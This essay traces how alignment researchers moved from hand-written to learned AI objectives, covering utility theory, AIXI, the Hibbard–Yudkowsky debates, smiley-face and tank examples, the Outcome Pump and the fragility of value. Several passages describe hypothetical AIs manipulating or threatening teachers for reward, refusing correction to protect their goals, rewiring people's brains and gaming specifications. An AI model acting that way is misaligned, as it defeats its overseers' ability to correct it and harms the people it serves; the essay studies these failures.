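# How alignment researchers came to expect learned rather than hand-written AI objectives

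## Reward, utility and the assumption of an explicit objective

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. A system's objective is whatever its builders design or train it to achieve, and much of the field's history concerns where that objective comes from. An objective is hand-written if people state its content themselves, as a formula, a program or a rule, and learned if the system infers the content from evidence about what people want, such as their behaviour, their judgements or their choices between two options.

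Early writers on advanced AI usually pictured a machine that maximizes an explicit goal, and they asked who would write the goal and what would happen if it was wrong. Between 2001 and 2018, researchers came to expect that machines would learn the goal from people. The shift was not complete, since proposals to learn values already existed in 2001 and hand-written rewards returned in the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. Both pictures rest on two borrowed ideas, utility and reward, which people often treat as one.

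### Utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent (anything that observes and acts) can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to, so it calculates the expected utility of each action by multiplying the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route over a rough bridge or a long route by road. A parcel that arrives on time is worth 10, a late one 4 and a broken one 0. The bridge gives a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of breaking the parcel, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The road always makes the parcel late, so its expected utility is 4 and the robot takes the bridge. If someone then decides that a broken parcel is worth −20, the bridge's expected utility falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20)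 = 1, and the robot takes the road. The robot has the same knowledge and does the same calculation as before, but it chooses a different route because a person changed the value of one outcome.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing the probability of a good or an evil as well as its size. It then follows the idea through Jeremy Bentham to Frank Ramsey's work of 1931. The result that mattered most for AI came in the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when numbers can represent an agent's preferences.

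Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** Its preferences do not run in a circle.
- **Independence.** If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
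- **Continuity.** If it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble the way the agent does. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

The theorem guarantees that such a function exists as a description of the agent's preferences, but not that the agent contains the function in a form someone could find and read. Much of the later disagreement stems from this distinction.

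### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

The word "reward" came into computer science from a different source, psychology, where, as Lambert and colleagues recount, Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner studied how consequences shape animal behaviour. In AI, a reward function is a rule that gives a number to what an agent does or observes at each step of training. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, based on what it has observed so far. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that adjusts a policy so that it receives more reward.

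"More" here means more in total, and later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the training algorithm tries to raise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the total.

Reinforcement learning "relies on the user to define the reward function", as the survey *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) puts it. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, implies that a user could express any goal in this form. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

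Bowling and colleagues interpreted the reward hypothesis as the claim that for any preferences over possible histories, some reward function and discount rank policies in the same order as the preferences do. They proved that a reward which depends only on the latest observation and action can match an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, which governs how a preference between two histories changes when the same experience precedes both. Not everyone accepts these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, for instance, that they rule out goals whose parts nobody can compare.

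Reward and utility are both numbers where more is better, but they are used differently. An agent with a utility function chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and using the function to score them. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked roughly this way, searching ahead through possible moves for winning positions. In RL, the reward function is typically outside the policy and used only during training. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm changes the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Once training stops, the policy can run without anyone computing a reward.

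Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, bases an argument on this difference. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. The robot need not come to pursue button presses as a result, and Turner thinks it is more likely to pursue tidy rooms. The argument covers methods that adjust a policy directly, including the common ones for training neural networks. It does not cover agents that calculate future reward when choosing an action, because reward is their objective.

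### AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer

The best-known agent of that kind is now called AIXI. Marcus Hutter described it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It exists only as a mathematical definition of an agent that would collect as much reward as possible in any world a computer could simulate. Several later proposals for learning human values start from it.

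In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. AIXI starts with no knowledge of which environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. It rules out any program whose output conflicts with the inputs received so far. Following Ockham's razor, it gives shorter programs more weight. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. AIXI then looks ahead through all possible sequences of actions and inputs to the end of its lifetime, uses these weights to average the total reward across the remaining programs, and takes the action with the highest average.

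No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but computers can run approximations of it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reported that one approximation had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance.

AIXI's definition specifies how to learn and plan, but not where the rewards come from. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward would combine the state of its battery and body with praise or punishment from human "teachers". His list of how such a robot might behave included manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward, alongside questions about drugs, suicide and laziness. Such manipulation follows directly from the definition, because AIXI maximizes the sum of the rewards it receives and the formula doesn't include the teacher's reasons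 for giving them.

### Why early writers expected an explicit objective

Hutter justified the assumption by its generality, writing in 2000 that most and perhaps all facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximizing some utility function, so it is enough to study goal-driven AI. This is a claim about what a theorist can write down, which is weaker than a forecast of what engineers will build. Hutter also admitted in the same passage that nobody knows the utility function in advance except in special cases, but people quoted this less often.

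In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's economics. He set out the two steps of the argument in his *AGI-08 Talk* in March 2008.

The first step in the argument is that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and gaining nothing by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such flaws, so a system that inspects itself has reason to remove them first, at least where they are easy to fix. A system that removed them all would behave as if it maximized expected utility.

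The second step moves from systems that behave as if they had a utility function to systems that actually contain one. A system that expects to rewrite its own code must make sure that future versions serve its present goals, so it has to know what those goals are. Omohundro (2008) therefore argues in *The basic AI drives* that self-improving systems will "clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions". The argument depends mostly on this step, which applies only to systems that can examine and modify themselves. For other systems, the argument shows only that they behave as if they had a utility function.

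Ordinary practice also supported the assumption of an explicit objective, because programmers of the period gave programs goals by writing them in code. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, already took this for granted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where a machine plays war games by rules for victory that people have given it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) describes how writing on AI risk turned to decision theory in the 2000s, following a wider trend in AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents that maximize expected value. It also challenges this approach by noting that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximize any utility function, so human-level intelligence cannot require it.

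### Three claims that come apart

Much of this literature conflates three claims: that advanced AI will have an explicit objective, that people will write that objective by hand, and that building AI this way is a good idea. A person can accept any one of these claims without the others, and many people did.

The most widely shared assumption was that advanced AI will have an explicit objective. Omohundro argued for it, and Hutter built a theory on it. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cited Omohundro for the view that many AIs will tend towards maximizing some goal. Researchers kept the assumption after they turned to learning. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, used a model in which the utility function could come from data or from a designer but had to be an explicit part of the AI. Shah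 said this was assumed "by fiat", and listed von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, AIXI and reinforcement learning as the usual supports for it. The title of a later forum post, *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, combines the assumption of an explicit objective with the expectation that it will be learned.

Fewer writers than one might suppose believed that people would write the content of an AI's objective by hand. People did so in Wiener's war-game example and in everyday RL work. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2003, held that it would be "up to the designers of the superintelligence to specify its original motivations", but a designer could do that by writing a goal or by choosing a procedure for learning one. Omohundro's argument did not depend on hand-written goals. In the 2008 talk, the builders may bury the goals somewhere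 in a complicated algorithm, and the machine later turns them into a utility function. Yudkowsky and colleagues rejected hand-writing because human values are extremely complicated. They wrote that the answer might be an AI that learns those values by watching people, asking questions or scanning brains.

People who worried about advanced AI mostly discussed hand-written objectives to warn against them. Wiener feared a machine that would win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Bostrom's later and more famous example is a superintelligence that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory because someone told it to make paperclips. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics were the stock example of a written code that fails. By 2015, Armstrong could treat the difficulty and danger of coding values directly as the accepted reason for having machines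 learn them, as he did in *Motivated Value Selection*.

Practical evidence for the warning comes from specification gaming, also called reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one experiment, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is a success for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a way to achieve the stated objective. It is a failure only for someone who wants the blocks stacked. This partly explains why RL researchers, who often worked with games that come with a score, were more comfortable with hand-written rewards than people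 thinking about machines acting in the real world. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because they can find loopholes that weaker ones miss.

Alignment plans that gave up on hand-writing an objective could still rely on an explicit one. One common plan was to capture what people want very accurately in a training objective, then get the AI to care about that objective and nothing else. Turner's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) also criticizes this plan. According to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, the essay argues that each step involves either a serious but unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

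Designs differ in what carries the objective, where the evidence for its content comes from, and what optimizes it, so asking who writes the goal is too coarse a way to compare them. In Deep Blue, code carried the objective, its content came from the rules of chess and the programmers' knowledge of the game, and a search through possible moves optimized it at every turn. In Hutter's robot, an input channel carries the objective, a battery sensor and some teachers supply the evidence, and an ideal planner optimizes it. With the trash-collecting robot, the button carries the objective during training, the evidence is one person's opinion of where the trash went, and the training algorithm optimizes it. Nobody can tell from the button what the finished policy then carries.

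## Two proposals of 2001 for machines that learn what is good

In 2001 two writers proposed that advanced AI should learn what is good from people instead of obeying rules that people write. Bill Hibbard, who worked on visualization at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his proposal as a short column in *Computer Graphics*. Eliezer Yudkowsky made his in a document almost as long as a book, written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They then spent years attacking each other's ideas, and by 2012 both had largely abandoned their 2001 proposals.

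### Hibbard's happiness recognizer

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began with Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey orders. He objected that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he pictured a machine governed by them as "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Constraining a machine by laws seemed to him like building intelligence out of the hand-written rules of an expert system, which doesn't work.

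Hibbard took his alternative from biology. Animals learn because some experiences, such as eating, reinforce behaviour and others, such as pain, discourage it. An intelligent machine would also need basic values of this kind to learn, so he wanted people to choose them, with unconditional love for all humans as the main one.

Hibbard's proposal had two steps. Engineers would first train relatively simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a far more intelligent machine as its reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The second machine could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and these predictions could serve as rewards too. This broadly resembles the method later used to train chatbots, in which one network learns to predict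 people's ratings and supplies the reward for another. But in Hibbard's version the standard of happiness is fixed once it is installed.

Hibbard himself saw that a machine that maximized average human happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he warned against reducing its values to a single number. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy where they need it. In the column he does not explain how to turn this into the single number that reinforcement learning requires. By 2006 Hibbard was suggesting rules for combining the happiness of many people, which he repeated in an email of 15 June 2006. The machine would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had nothing to gain by killing anyone, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. People would write these rules by hand, although the machine would learn to recognize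 happiness from examples.

### Goals as hypotheses

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called an AI "Friendly" if it benefits people and does not harm them. He assumed that programmers would make mistakes about its goals, and asked what would make it willing to let them fix those mistakes.

An invented conversation shows the difficulty. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI sets out to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer protests and asks it to revise its goals, the AI refuses because a revision would lead to fewer copies. In a second version, the AI has a higher goal, which it takes to be maximizing the programmer's satisfaction with the AI's goals, so it offers to rewire the programmer's brain.

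The first AI refuses correction because it is certain of its goals. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers want to delete the third. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it stops the programmers, but only two if it lets them go ahead. It judges both futures by the goals it has now, and the first satisfies them better, so it stops the programmers. Omohundro's self-improving machines would protect their goals for the same reason.

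Goals that serve as means to something else do not cause this trouble. An AI that fetches an umbrella to keep someone dry has no reason to keep the plan once it learns that the rain has stopped. Yudkowsky wanted an AI's highest goals to be open to evidence in the same way, and called the idea external reference semantics. The AI would aim at whatever Friendliness really is, and would treat its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis. The programmers' statements would then be evidence about what the AI is already trying to achieve.

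He compared this with two simpler designs. If an AI aims to satisfy whatever its memory holds under the label "Friendliness", it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, a failure known as wireheading. If it aims at one fixed description, it has no reason to do this, but it will defend the description against the programmers' improvements as well as against accidents. An AI that aims at Friendliness as something external has a reason to avoid both failures, because Friendliness stays the same even if the contents of memory are replaced or the description is mistaken.

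Yudkowsky worked through an example in which an AI is 90% sure that some act is Friendly. It expects the programmers to approve of 80% of Friendly acts and 1% of unFriendly ones. It expects them to object to 90% of unFriendly acts and hardly any Friendly ones, and otherwise to say nothing. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, this gives:

| Programmers' response | Worlds where the act is Friendly | Worlds where it is unFriendly | Chance that it is Friendly |
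|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Say nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |
| Object | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Before any response | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |

If the programmers approve, the AI can rule out every world in which they do not. That leaves 72,100 worlds, and the act is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86%. If the programmers say nothing, the AI's confidence rises only a little from its initial level, to 95.24%, because these programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad act than a good one. A single objection is enough to overturn the AI's initial confidence.

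The same approach distinguishes pleasing a user from being Friendly. Yudkowsky imagined a data-mining AI that fulfils users' requests because it is 98% confident that doing so is Friendly. A user might press a "happy user" button while the programmers type that the AI has been unFriendly. The AI could learn exceptions from such cases, and Yudkowsky's example of an exception was a request from Saddam Hussein.

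Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep the programmers around. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Usually this makes no difference, because the same doubt about the description lowers the score of almost every plan. It matters when a plan would cut the AI off from further evidence, because the AI could then no longer correct the description. The AI can see the value of asking without first guessing the answer. If Friendliness could be either of two things, and the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50% chance if it doesn't, then asking is better whichever of the two is true.

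Yudkowsky warned that putting probabilities on goals was not enough. Programmers could build a system in which certain events, such as typed messages, raise or lower the number attached to each goal. Those numbers might only be strengths, and "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." The stated goals would then be proxies for the events that adjust them, and the AI would have a reason to cause those events, much as the AI in the second conversation wanted to produce satisfaction. In Yudkowsky's design, an approving message counts as evidence because the AI believes that the programmers' knowledge of Friendliness caused it. The AI would have no reason to force them to type such a message, because a forced message would not be evidence.

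This protection depends on the AI having the right beliefs about its programmers, and at first those beliefs come from the programmers too. They type in that they have accurate knowledge of Friendliness, and the AI expects that they would not have typed it if it were false. Yudkowsky admitted this was circular but did not think it fatal. His calculation shows how an AI should learn if it already has a concept that refers to Friendliness and a good model of the people talking about it, but it does not explain how to build either.

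In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the Singularity Institute had left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined. He argued that only an AI that was already superintelligent could apply the Institute's definition of friendliness, and that nothing specified the values that would guide its learning before then. Yudkowsky replied in May 2003 that his own theory was "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to be expressed entirely in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory input and computations the AI knows how to perform. Hibbard considered his own proposal more practical, and argued in another email that month that current or near-future machine learning could recognize emotions in faces and voices.

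Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about whether a machine's values should stay open to change. Yudkowsky thought a plain reinforcement learner would freeze its goals as soon as it could modify itself, because it would remove any part of itself that might change them. Hibbard (2002), replying by email, accepted much of this prediction and welcomed it, since the machine would be locked into serving human happiness. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, Hibbard answered, "Getting what I want makes me happy," which implied that the goal needed little correction. Yudkowsky thought programmers were likely to be wrong about the goal, and wanted a machine that could recover from their mistake.

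### Smiley faces and tanks

By 2003 Yudkowsky was also arguing that Hibbard's machine would not learn happiness. In a passage that Hibbard quoted in May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that either a drug called "euphoride" or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy a goal based on happy faces and voices. The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people with mannequins.

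Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would look beyond the immediate signal. A baby loves its mother at first for warmth, milk and smiles, and those simple values grow into richer ones as the child comes to understand her. In the same way, a machine would build a model of the world that links human happiness to family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness to drug addiction.

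The argument became better known when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure in a book chapter on AI risk. The chapter's draft asked whether such an AI would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that it was contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He also objected, in an email of 5 June 2006, that the chapter criticized an idea he had since revised. In a 2004 paper, he had replaced the fixed recognizer with one that would keep learning what happiness is, guided by whether people agreed with it.

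Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell the two apart, since a simple comparison can detect a single-pixel difference between images. In his email of 12 June 2006 he argued that the difficulty was whether the machine would put them in the categories its designers wanted. In an earlier reply he had explained why training would not fix this. While the machine is young it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they do not count. Once it can make them, their number outweighs people's frowns.

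Yudkowsky (2008) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Magical Categories*. Suppose people train a machine with three smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later it encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. A concept that includes only human smiles and one that also includes the molecular ones fit the training labels equally well, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them.

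A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept can include or exclude each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. A machine can learn from a realistic number of examples only if it already favours some concepts over others, a tendency known as inductive bias. Yudkowsky argued that people's sense of what counts as a smile depends on their values. He said they know that a molecular smiley face is wrong because they know what they want the machine to do, and the training pictures do not contain that knowledge. This was part of his argument that human values are too complex to write down.

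He illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It correctly sorts another 100 photographs they had held back. The Pentagon tries the network on its own pictures, and it does no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

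Yudkowsky wrote that the story "might or might not be fact" and that he had never found an original source. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later claimed to be its origin, in an email that appears in the forum discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. He recalled hearing a talk, about half a century earlier, on training a network to detect tanks, and remarking from the audience that the picture with tanks came from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day. Yudkowsky's version reverses the weather, and Fredkin describes only suggesting what the network might have learned. The story clearly illustrates a real possibility, but it is not evidence that the failure ever happened.

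Hibbard's strongest answer was that people mostly solve the same problem. Nobody sees every possible example of a human being, yet almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't one. Hibbard argued in June 2006 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it received reward for agreeing with them. A huge number of possible concepts fit the same labels, but learners do not choose among them at random, so the dispute depends on how a particular learner generalizes to new cases.

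Sixteen years after *Magical Categories* was published, Turner, whose argument about reward and trash-collecting robots appeared above, commented on the essay. Turner reported that a language model had given the right answer when asked about the molecular smiley face, and concluded that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias. Other commenters replied that Yudkowsky would have expected a capable AI to know which answer people would rate highly. One correct answer can't settle how every system will generalize, but it counts against the idea that learning from human examples leaves such a case hopelessly undetermined. It is weaker evidence about what a system will try to bring about.

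### Learning happiness and maximizing it

The AI researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had drawn that distinction in the original comments on *Magical Categories*. Legg thought that a superintelligence would need reliable abstract concepts and so would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident, but that it could still fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal. Yudkowsky replied that this made matters worse for Hibbard, because a machine that could tell smiles from happiness, but was rewarded for smiles, would keep pursuing smiles.

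The smiley-face scenario requires both a mistaken concept of a smile and a machine that maximizes whatever fits that concept. A program that sorts holiday photographs could count molecular smiley faces as smiles without doing any harm, because nobody would ever show it one. But a powerful machine rewarded for every smile has an incentive to find the easiest thing to make that counts as a smile, and to make as many as it can, even if none existed before.

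Correcting the mistake would not make the machine safe. *Magical Categories* considers an AI whose concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly, and concludes that it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem for Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which agreement from people reinforces the definition of happiness. The machine's concept of agreement could be mistaken instead, and it would still have an incentive to exploit the mistake by manufacturing things that resemble people agreeing.

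Hibbard retracted the proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). He acknowledged that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction", the phrase he had used in a later version of the idea. He still considered the objection about smiley faces mistaken, and called it moot. He credited Hutter and the researcher Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, and said that one of his formal papers from 2012 had superseded the proposal.

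The machine in this retraction recognizes satisfaction correctly. The people it has altered really are satisfied, so a more accurate recognizer would give it the same reward. Trying to fix this means choosing a different thing to maximize, such as the satisfaction of only those wants people had before the machine changed them. Hibbard's early worry about a machine that kills unhappy people to raise the average involves the same problem, as does Yudkowsky's drug, if it makes people truly happy. The mannequin and tank examples, by contrast, show failures to learn the intended concept, which better examples or a better learner could in principle prevent.

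Yudkowsky had described something very like Hibbard's error eleven years earlier, when his imaginary AI offered to rewire its programmer's brain. Treating goals as hypotheses was meant to prevent this, but his own conversations show that another danger remains. In the third version, the AI takes the programmer's words as evidence of what its goals should be and agrees at once to change them, but it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. The AI checks what the programmer meant before acting only in the fourth version, after more safeguards and some practice with past mistakes. By June 2006 Yudkowsky could not think of any positive proposal in the document that he would still call correct, except perhaps its account of the value of gathering information, which was already a standard result.

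## The argument that human values are too complex to write down

In a 2001 document, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would describe Friendliness badly. In 2007, he used the example of a machine with no mind to explain why any description short enough for a person to write would be bad.

### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a pocket device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on what has just happened. Suppose the user sets this probability at 99% if a coin lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. A fair coin will then come up tails 99 times in 100, because the device erases nearly every history in which it lands heads. The user has to write the rule that assigns a reset probability to each outcome, and this rule serves as a utility function.

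The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is trapped inside. The device doesn't accept English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

The device needs no malice to do this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a neighbour has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her 20 metres away, and the gas main has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and throwing her 100 metres. Suppose also that every extra 10 metres makes the device ten times more likely to keep a history. The explosion starts out 1,000 times less likely than the rescue, but its extra 80 metres make the device 100 million times more likely to keep it, so the explosion ends up 100,000 times more likely than the rescue.

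The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always resets histories in which someone presses the button. As the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills them. Their death makes a reset less likely because it prevents the press.

If the user forbids outcomes that scatter the building's materials, the mother might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. The user can keep adding exceptions, but they come up with each one by foreseeing a result they hate and banning the event that led to it. Nobody's brain stores a ready-made rule against blowing up a building with one's mother inside. To be safe, the list of exceptions would have to include the user's judgment of every possible course of events, which Yudkowsky compared to programming a chess computer by listing a move for every position.

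The user wanted their mother to be alive, but also unhurt and not terrified. They would let the family dog die to save her, though they would rather the dog survived. Yudkowsky then asked about the life of a convicted murderer, then two murderers, then every copy of a Bach fugue. Any of these judgements might matter, and the user can't know in advance which ones will. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

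### Complexity and fragility

This conclusion rests on two claims. The first, called the complexity of value, is that no short description captures what people value. The second, called the fragility of value, is that a description with one part missing can lose most of what matters.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A short program can print "ab" a million times, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Yudkowsky argued that because a brain is finite, some finite program would reproduce all its judgements, but that the program need not be small.

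Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, such as health, knowledge, beauty and friendship. It argues that the list would not fit into one page of Python code, since many of its items have no simple definition that separates the valuable kind from the worthless kind. It also admits that nobody can establish this without first settling what makes something good. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* leaves room for the opposite view, that only some human values matter morally and those few are manageable. The complexity of human values is therefore a plausible conjecture, and nobody has measured it.

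People also have poor access to their own values, which makes those values even harder to write down. Muehlhauser and Helm's *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* cites an experiment in which participants explained why they preferred faces they had not chosen.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argued that human values are fragile by imagining minds that each lacked one of them. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not discovery itself, might have that feeling forever without learning anything. Yudkowsky thought there was more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, though he did not think this was true of every value.

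Something can be complex without being fragile. An encyclopedia that loses one entry is still nearly as useful. A phone number is short but fragile, because one wrong digit connects you to a stranger, not to someone 90% like the friend you meant to call. Yudkowsky used this comparison in his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. Human values are fragile in this way only if something optimizes hard for an incomplete description of them. A system that gives no weight to a good will sacrifice all of it for a slight gain in anything it does weigh. A weak system can't do much of this, and strong rivals may prevent a system from doing it.

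*On the fragility of values* uses a toy model to narrow the claim. A utility function U has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and a world's score on U is its lowest score on any component. If the programmers forget autonomy, a machine can maximize the other ninety-nine and leave autonomy at zero, so the world scores zero on U. But suppose they include all hundred and accidentally add an unrelated goal worth between 0 and 1. If the best possible world scores 90 on U, the machine will never choose one that scores below 89, because the unrelated goal can add at most 1. So values are fragile while people are defining them but fairly robust once they are defined.

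One reader replied that a value left out of an AI's objective would not necessarily disappear, since the modern world produces plenty of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximize it. Autonomy might survive in the same way if it helps to bring about other things people value, but only as long as it remains useful to the machine.

### Why the argument both favours learning and counts against it

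If nobody can write a description of human values, a machine will have to get it from people. Yudkowsky reached this conclusion in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". But a description too long for a person to write is also long for a machine to learn, and the machine needs a source for its content.

Suppose the machine learns from yes-or-no judgements. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers to n judgements, so they can tell apart at most 2ⁿ hypotheses about what people value. Ten judgements can single out one hypothesis among 1,024, and 300 can single out one among roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰.

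Three hundred judgements are too few to single out one page of code. A page of Python might hold 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits at eight bits each, so there are 2^16,000 possible pages. If each judgement rules out half of the pages still remaining, 2^15,700 are left after all 300. The judgements supply 300 bits, about as much as 37 characters of text, and according to Arbital, even a whole page would be too short to specify human values.

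Real judgements usually supply less than one bit each. If the learner is already 95% sure the answer will be yes, the answer provides about 0.29 bits on average, so 300 such answers provide about 86 bits. The most informative questions are those whose answers the learner can't predict, and somebody has to think of those questions.

A few hundred judgements can still be enough for a learner that already has most of the description. If it has narrowed the possibilities to a thousand, ten well-chosen judgements will identify the right one. The counting argument is therefore compatible with machines learning human values, but it shows that the labels can't supply most of the description, so the result depends on what the learner starts with or on much richer evidence, such as books and video. The argument about smiles in *Magical Categories* was an example of the same problem.

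Requiring an exact description is also too strict, because a learner only needs one that gives the right verdicts in the cases that arise. Learning theory can guarantee that a learner with enough examples will have a low error rate on new cases from the same source. But this guarantee may not help, because a strong optimizer pushes toward extreme cases that nobody thought to label, as the Outcome Pump shows.

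Arbital adds a reason to expect values to generalize worse than factual knowledge. Reasoning about facts has a compact core, so a machine that learns to solve problems A, B and C will probably also solve D. If values have no such core, getting A, B and C right may not determine the right answer to D. This argument is no stronger than the claim that values are complex. It may also be weaker for a system that already knows a great deal about people, because such a system may easily learn a concept that would take a long program to define from scratch.

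### Writing a procedure instead of the content

People could instead write down a procedure for finding out what they value and have the machine carry it out. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed one three years before the Outcome Pump. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but disappoint him. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition" because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

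The proposal extends this from one missing fact to everything people don't know and haven't thought through. An AI would study people's minds and work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who never kills out of hatred, his extrapolated wishes do not include the murder. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

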